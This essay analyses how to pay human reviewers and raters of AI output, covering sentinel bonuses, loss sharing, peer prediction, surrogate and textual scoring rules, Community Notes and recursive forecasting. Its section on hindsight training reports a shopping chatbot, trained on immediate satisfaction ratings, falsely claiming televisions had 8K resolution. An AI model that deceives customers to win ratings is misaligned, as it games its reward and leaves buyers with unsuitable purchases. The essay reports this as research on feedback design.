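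Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy. On photographs where people usually do better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. They report these differences as highly significant, but the overall gain was about 0.09 standard deviations and the gain on those photographs was 0.25. With 60 people in each group, a difference normally has to be about 0.36 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The evidence that bonuses changed how often people accepted the AI's answer is much stronger than the evidence that they improved the answers.

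The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with no bonus. That may be a good trade for a hospital but a poor one for a company labelling millions of photographs.

Targeting reviews can still save a lot of money when the company knows where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of tasks, but all its errors fall within an identifiable tenth of the tasks, so it is wrong on 10% of those. If reviewers check only that tenth, the company can pay 5 per correct answer instead of 50. Its expected cost, averaged over all tasks, falls from 49.75 to about 0.48 per task, and the reviewers catch as many errors. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Targeting doesn't help with errors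 the AI makes when it is confident, because those never reach a reviewer.

### Charging reviewers for the damage

A company could instead charge reviewers a share s of the loss L that each missed error later causes. A rare error may be very expensive, so even a small share could get a reviewer's attention. But the reviewer pays only if the AI makes an error, which still happens with probability p, so the reviewer's effort is p × s × L. A charge of 50 produces the same effort as a payment of 50 per correct answer: 0.5 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and 0.05 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

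Charging for missed errors is much cheaper for the company, though. With an error rate of 1% and an effort of 0.5, the reviewer misses one error in every 200 tasks and pays an average of 0.25 per task. A fee of 0.375 per task covers this and the cost of the effort, so the company's net cost is 0.125 per task. As the AI improved, the company could keep both the effort and its net cost the same by raising the charge for each missed error in inverse proportion to the error rate.

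Yin and colleagues rule out loss sharing by assuming that a reviewer never has to pay the company. This is realistic because reviewers have limited liability in practice. If the AI is wrong 0.01% of the time, the charge has to be 5,000, which is more than a reviewer earns from 13,000 tasks. Loss sharing therefore avoids the paradox only for reviewers who can afford the losses.

However, a company shouldn't always want the same effort from its reviewers. The best effort in this model balances the damage from missed errors against the burden of reviewing, and equals p × L, up to a maximum of 1. A reviewer who bears the whole loss chooses this level. If a missed error causes a loss of 50, the best effort falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

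Lijo reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people stop checking altogether once errors are rare enough. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and missing it creates ten hours of work later. A reviewer who has to do all of this work should check the AI's drafts only if more than 0.85% of them contain an error. If the reviewer has to do only a tenth of the later work, but still all of the checking and correcting, the threshold rises to 10%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the first reviewer would spend about nine minutes checking each one and the second wouldn't check at all.

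The gap is widest for rare disasters, which are often the reason for having a human reviewer. Suppose an error has a 0.01% chance of occurring and would cost $1 million. If one unit in the model is a dollar, the best effort is the maximum, 1. A reviewer who can lose no more than $1,000 makes an effort of only 0.1. If the company can trace only one in five missed errors to the reviewer responsible, that effort falls to 0.02.

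De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, consider whether the developers or the operators of an AI system should be legally liable for the harm its false statements cause. In their model, making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. Likewise, a charge too small to make a reviewer check more carefully just moves some of the company's risk to the reviewer, who is less able to bear it.

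A company can still use what it learns about losses to decide how much to pay for sentinel tasks. If the bonus times the share of sentinels equals p × L, reviewers make the same effort as if they bore the whole loss, but they never owe anything. With an error rate of 1% and a loss of 50, this gives the bonus of 10 on 5% of tasks. The company has to know the AI's error rate to do this, and that takes more checking as the AI improves. By Lijo's calculation, a company that wants to be 95% sure the rate is below 0.85% must check 352 drafts and find no errors. For a rate below 0.01%, it would need to check about 30,000.

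## Raters judged by what other raters decide later

Golden questions and planted errors require somebody to know the right answer, and nobody does when the question is whether a restaurant is good or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. A principal can still compare raters with each other, for example by paying a diner if the next diner gives the restaurant the same rating.

But paying for matches encourages people to hide unusual experiences. If most customers like a restaurant, someone who had a bad meal there should still expect the next customer to have a good one, so reporting a good meal pays better. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes *peer prediction*, which pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report.

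### Turning a rating into a forecast

In their example, half of all products are high quality and half are low. People have a good experience with 85% of the high-quality products they try and 45% of the low-quality ones. A principal who knows these figures can turn each report into a forecast. The chance that the next person has a good experience is 71% after one good experience and 54% after one bad one.

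Suppose Ana has a bad experience and the principal will compare her report with Ben's. If the principal paid her for matching Ben, she would report "good", because he is slightly more likely to say that. Under peer prediction, the principal instead uses her report to forecast how likely Ben is to report "good", and gives her the Brier score of that forecast. If she reports "bad", the forecast is 0.54, which is what she believes. If she reports "good", it is 0.71, which lowers her expected score by (0.71 − 0.54)², or about 0.03.

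| Situation | Ana's expected score for "good" | Ana's expected score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana had a good experience, Ben is honest | 0.795 | 0.764 |
| Ana had a bad experience, Ben is honest | 0.720 | 0.751 |
| Ben always reports "good" | 0.917 | 0.784 |
| Ben always reports "bad" | 0.494 | 0.713 |

The first two rows show that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if Ben is honest, Ana does best by being honest too. Miller and colleagues prove this for any strictly proper scoring rule. Ana doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the principal's calculation.

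The last two rows show two other equilibria. If Ben reports "good" whatever happens, Ana should do the same. Each then scores 0.917, compared with an average of 0.780 when both are honest, and neither has to try the product.

Even when the other raters are honest, a rater gains little by trying the product. Someone who reports "good" without trying it expects a score of 0.769, only 0.011 less than an honest rater who tries it. If trying it takes effort worth 10 cents, the principal has to pay more than $9 per point. Miller and colleagues show that a high enough rate always exists, provided the other raters try the product and report honestly.

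The principal also has to know how often people like good and bad products, which it can estimate from past ratings. A rater who knows something about the other rater's tastes is harder to deal with. For example, an economist reviewing a research proposal may know that the computer scientist on the panel will dislike it, and she can improve her score by reporting what she expects him to think. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for a separate rating from the viewpoint of each discipline, so that she can report both her own opinion and the one she expects from him.

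### Making empty agreement unprofitable

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites experiments in which raters reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one. One remedy, from Miller and colleagues, is to make the payments sum to zero, as in a common pool. But raters who agree without looking at what they are rating still avoid the work.

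A better remedy uses several products. The principal pays Ana 1 if she and Ben agree about the same product, and deducts 1 if her report matches Ben's on a different product. If both always say "good", the payment and the deduction cancel. Honest raters agree about the same product 62.5% of the time and about different products 54.5% of the time, so they earn 0.08 on average.

Ana also has no reason to hide a bad experience. Ben reports "bad" for 35% of products, but Ana's bad experience raises the chance that he will report "bad" for this one to 46%. She therefore expects to gain about 0.11 by reporting "bad" and to lose about 0.11 by reporting "good".

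Two raters who both reverse every report would earn the same as honest ones. Liu and Chen note that the later mechanisms that make honesty the most profitable equilibrium still have at least one other equilibrium that pays equally well. Reversing every report takes as much work as honesty and also requires some coordination, so it seems a smaller danger than everyone saying "good".

A company can adapt this method to comparisons between chatbot replies by using a third reply. If Ana prefers reply A to reply B, she should expect other people to choose A over some reply C more often than they choose B over C. The company asks one annotator to compare A with C and another to compare B with C. If Ana chose A, she gains 1 if the first annotator prefers A and loses 1 if the second prefers B. If she chose B, the company reverses the signs. If she thinks the first annotator has a 70% chance of preferring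 A and the second has a 50% chance of preferring B, she expects to gain 0.2 by choosing A and to lose 0.2 by choosing B.

If all raters choose at random, they earn nothing on average. But if they all choose the longer reply, they make money, because the longer of two replies is also more likely to be longer than a third. These payments reward information that raters share, whether or not the company wants it.

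### Jurors paid for joining the majority

Some online courts use the simple matching rule anyway. Kleros, which runs on the Ethereum blockchain, asks anonymous jurors to vote on disputes and pays those who vote with the majority. In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach analyse a similar rule in which the majority splits a reward and the minority splits a loss. If the reward and the loss are each $100 and five jurors vote four to one, each of the four gets $25 and the fifth pays $100.

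They assume that jurors don't care who wins the dispute. They then prove that, whatever the payments, it is an equilibrium for nobody to study the case. If the others vote by tossing coins, reading all the evidence doesn't make a juror more likely to end up in the majority. They also prove that every equilibrium with a good chance of reaching the right verdict has a mirror image with the same chance of reaching the wrong one. The payment depends only on how many people voted each way, so it is the same if everyone votes the opposite way.

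Past cases can help jurors settle on the better equilibrium. In the model, jurors compare earlier verdicts with their own view of those cases. Those who usually agreed with the verdicts vote for what they believe, and those who usually disagreed vote for the opposite. Competent jurors therefore have a reason to be honest if the court has a good record, but a reason to continue its mistakes if the record is bad.

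The payments also have to be large enough. In one of Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's examples, a juror who puts in effort x judges the case correctly with probability 1 − e^(−x)/2. Jurors make no effort unless they expect a correct vote to pay at least 2 more than a wrong one, measured in units of effort. That difference has to be 4 for jurors to be right 75% of the time and 10 for 90%. In simulations, courts where most jurors were well informed reached correct verdicts when the payments were set appropriately.

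### Correcting for a verdict that is sometimes wrong

If a company knows how often later verdicts are wrong, it can adjust the payment for those errors instead of relying on an equilibrium. Suppose raters report the probability that an AI's answer is correct, and reviewers later accept or reject the answer. The company knows from earlier tests that reviewers reject 20% of correct answers and accept 10% of incorrect ones.

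Liu and Chen's *surrogate scoring rule* makes the average payment equal to the score the rater would have received against the truth. Let S₁ be the rater's proper score if the answer is really correct, and S₀ the score if it is not. Let e₁ be the chance that reviewers reject a correct answer, and e₀ the chance that they accept an incorrect one. The company pays

- if reviewers accept: [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
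- if reviewers reject: [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

To check this, suppose the answer is correct. Reviewers accept it with probability 1 − e₁ and reject it with probability e₁. Averaging the two payments with these weights cancels the S₀ terms and leaves S₁ multiplied by (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₁ − e₀. Dividing by the denominator gives S₁. The same steps give S₀ if the answer is incorrect.

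For example, a rater who reports 0.8 would have a Brier score of 0.96 if the answer is correct and 0.36 if it is not. The company pays 1.131 if reviewers accept the answer and 0.274 if they reject it:

| Answer | Average payment | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 × 1.131 + 0.2 × 0.274 | 0.96 |
| Incorrect | 0.1 × 1.131 + 0.9 × 0.274 | 0.36 |

The rater should therefore report honestly, just as if the company could see the truth, but the payment is riskier. The gap between the two payments is the gap between the two Brier scores divided by 1 − e₁ − e₀ (0.7 here). If reviewers were right only 55% of the time on both kinds of answer, the divisor would be 0.1, and the company would need many more answers to tell a good rater from a lucky one.

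If no reviewers are available, Liu and Chen use another rater's report as the verdict and estimate the error rates from how often raters agree. Suppose 60% of answers are correct and raters make errors at the rates above. One rater will call an answer correct 52% of the time, two will both do so 38.8% of the time, and three will all do so 30.8%. Only one pair of error rates fits these three figures, as long as the company knows whether most of the answers are correct. Without knowing that, it couldn't tell honest raters from raters who reverse every judgment. If everyone always says "correct", the estimated error rates imply that the reports contain no information, and nobody gets paid.

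With enough raters and tasks, honesty is then each rater's best strategy, whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than peer prediction gives, but it assumes that each rater treats all tasks alike and that raters' mistakes are independent. If the raters all trust any answer that cites a source, they will always agree, and their calculated accuracy can be perfect even when they are wrong.

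Liu and Chen found that their surrogate scores ranked reports much as ordinary proper scores did on seven sets of human judgments. In a forecasting competition, the scores also came close to participants' true average Brier scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) tests the method on forecasts about scientific claims, giving more weight to forecasters with higher surrogate scores. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a similar method, proxy scoring, which also builds a substitute for the outcome from the forecasts alone, whereas WOMAC uses real outcomes.

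### Scoring a written review

Many judgments are too detailed to express as a number. A student who reviews a classmate's proof may write that the argument is right but one step is missing. An instructor can later review the same proof, and a language model can compare the two reviews. But simply asking the model to grade the student's review encourages padding, because invented criticisms can raise the expected grade.

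Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, build on an earlier method that turns a review into a set of small forecasts:

1. A language model lists the points that instructors make about a particular assignment, such as whether the first step of the proof is correct.
2. It checks whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
3. It does the same for the instructor's review.
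4. A proper scoring rule compares the two on each point, treating silence as a forecast equal to how often the point is true across the class.

Suppose one proof in five has an error in its first step. One rule that the earlier method used gives these scores:

| Student's review | Instructor finds an error | Instructor finds none | Expected score without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an error | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
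| Says the step is correct | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't checked the step gains nothing by guessing, even though answering "correct" would be right 80% of the time. A student who always knows the answer averages 0.7.

This rule keeps students honest, but it can give a missing comma as much weight as a fatal error. Lu and colleagues therefore choose a separate proper rule for each point, to bring the total as close as possible to the instructor's grade for the review. On 516 reviews from two university algorithms classes, the new scores had a correlation of 0.717 with instructors' grades, compared with 0.294 for the better of two earlier versions. Each assignment had only about 23 reviews, so the rules may do worse on reviews they weren't fitted to.

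Lu and colleagues' method needs an instructor's review of each piece of work it scores, but the company or school can limit scoring to random spot checks. The method also gives no credit for a good point that no instructor made, so an expert paid this way to criticise AI answers would have no reason to report a new kind of mistake.

### Community Notes and its raters

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, rewards its raters with standing instead of money. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

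Twitter, as X was then called, announced the reward in 2022. New volunteers start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and can write notes once it reaches five. According to the rule quoted by Social Media Today, Rating Impact rises when somebody rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. It falls when the rating is the opposite. According to an older copy of the Community Notes documentation, ratings made after a note has a status still help decide that status but don't affect the rater's own score. Raters therefore can't raise their Rating Impact by copying a status they have already seen.

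Raters can still gain points by guessing the verdict. Suppose a rater is sure that a note is accurate but thinks that, if it gets a status, there is only a 40% chance it will be "Helpful". If a match adds one point and a mismatch subtracts one, rating the note helpful loses 0.2 points on average and rating it unhelpful gains 0.2. This is the same matching rule that failed in Ana's case, without peer prediction's correction.

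The guess takes some judgment because the rater has to predict which notes people on both sides will accept, and clear, well-sourced notes probably have an advantage. But the rule doesn't compare notes with facts that emerge later, so a rater who recognises an accurate but unpopular note gets no credit for it.

The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that 87.7% of notes proposed on X between January 2021 and January 2025 stayed at "Needs More Ratings", without reaching a verdict. A rater who chose notes at random and always matched the verdict when there was one would need about 41 ratings to earn five points, at one point per match. Raters can earn points much faster by choosing notes whose fate looks obvious, but those are the notes where another opinion helps least. The Decoder also cites research finding that 5% to 20% of raters can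 strategically suppress helpful notes. Honest raters then earn nothing for supporting those notes, and they lose standing if the final status is "Not Helpful".

AI systems now write some of the notes. X lets approved developers submit them automatically, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in data up to March 2026. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that in February 2026 X also began letting its own AI, Grok, draft notes that volunteers then rate and help revise. When the developer programme began, Analytics India Magazine reported that AI writers could propose notes but not rate them.

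This leaves the verdict to people, but it also makes their approval the target for anyone building an AI writer. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* reports that an accurate, neutral note could still fail to win raters' approval. A developer who wants more notes displayed therefore has a reason to train the AI on what raters approve. If the raters are partly guessing what others will approve, the AI learns from those guesses too.

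### Waiting for the consequences

People who rate a chatbot as soon as a conversation ends are also guessing, because they don't yet know whether its advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes if the rating comes later. The main experiment used a shopping chatbot that had access to the features of three products. The customer couldn't see these features, so they had to ask the chatbot, for example, which television had 8K resolution.

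They measured how well each customer really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible score was 1.

They trained two versions of the chatbot, with a larger language model playing the customer and judging the service. The judge compared conversations immediately for one version, and for the other only after learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. As training on immediate judgments continued, satisfaction rose but the score for customers' real results fell below zero. In one example, that chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it.

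Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the service out of 5 before and after finding out whether the purchase was suitable, and buyers could then return the product:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
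| Customer's real result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so neither a company that relied on them nor an annotator paid to predict them would have had a reason to choose the more honest chatbot.

Hindsight works here because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claims. A more persuasive sales pitch can't change whether the judge finds that the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that this still holds if a language model simulates the outcome and makes mistakes, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on the conversation. But if the simulator misses a defect, the chatbot won't learn to mention it. Simulation was easy in the shopping task because a table listed every feature. There is no such table for medical or career advice, and the consequences may take years to appear.

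The judge in this study was an AI, and nobody paid it according to the outcome. The improvement came from giving it better information before it judged. A company could do the same for human raters without changing how it pays them, for instance by asking for a rating a week after the purchase.

### Paying for a chain of forecasts

Some outcomes take too long even for that. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, suggests splitting a long forecast into short steps. The proposal is for AI models that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering. Such a model might have no reason to try hard on a question that takes three months to resolve. For an election on November 7, the developer would

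1. ask the model in August what it will predict in September, and score this against the September answer,
2. ask in September what it will predict in October, and score this against the October answer, and
3. ask in October who will win, and score this against the result.

The argument for honesty works backwards from October. The model does best then by reporting its true belief, so in September it does best by reporting the average of the forecasts it might make in October. If it thinks the October forecast is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, it should report 0.6, which is also its current probability that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies in August.

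Biases can build up along the chain. If the model is known to have an optimistic bias of 0.02 per forecast, the October forecast will be 0.02 too high, September's 0.04 and August's 0.06. Arun expects training to correct this, because each biased forecast produces an error that the developer can see and penalise.

The chain also has to end with a real outcome, or the model could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 every time. Miller and colleagues describe the same weakness when raters report one after another and each is scored against the next. The last rater has no reason to be honest because nobody follows, which removes the previous rater's reason too, and so on back to the first. They suggest having the last three raters report at the same time and scoring them against each other in a ring. This makes honesty an equilibrium again, but it brings back the equilibria in which everybody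 gives the same uninformative answer.

A principal who used the chain with people, perhaps to avoid waiting ten years to pay a rating agency, would face a problem that doesn't arise with Arun's short-sighted models. Suppose a forecaster reported 0.5 in September and by October believes 0.9. The principal will score the September report against the October one, and then the October report against the result. Under a squared penalty, a forecaster who cares about both payments does best by reporting 0.7 in October, halfway between the old forecast and the new belief. To get honest updates, the principal would need a different person for each step.
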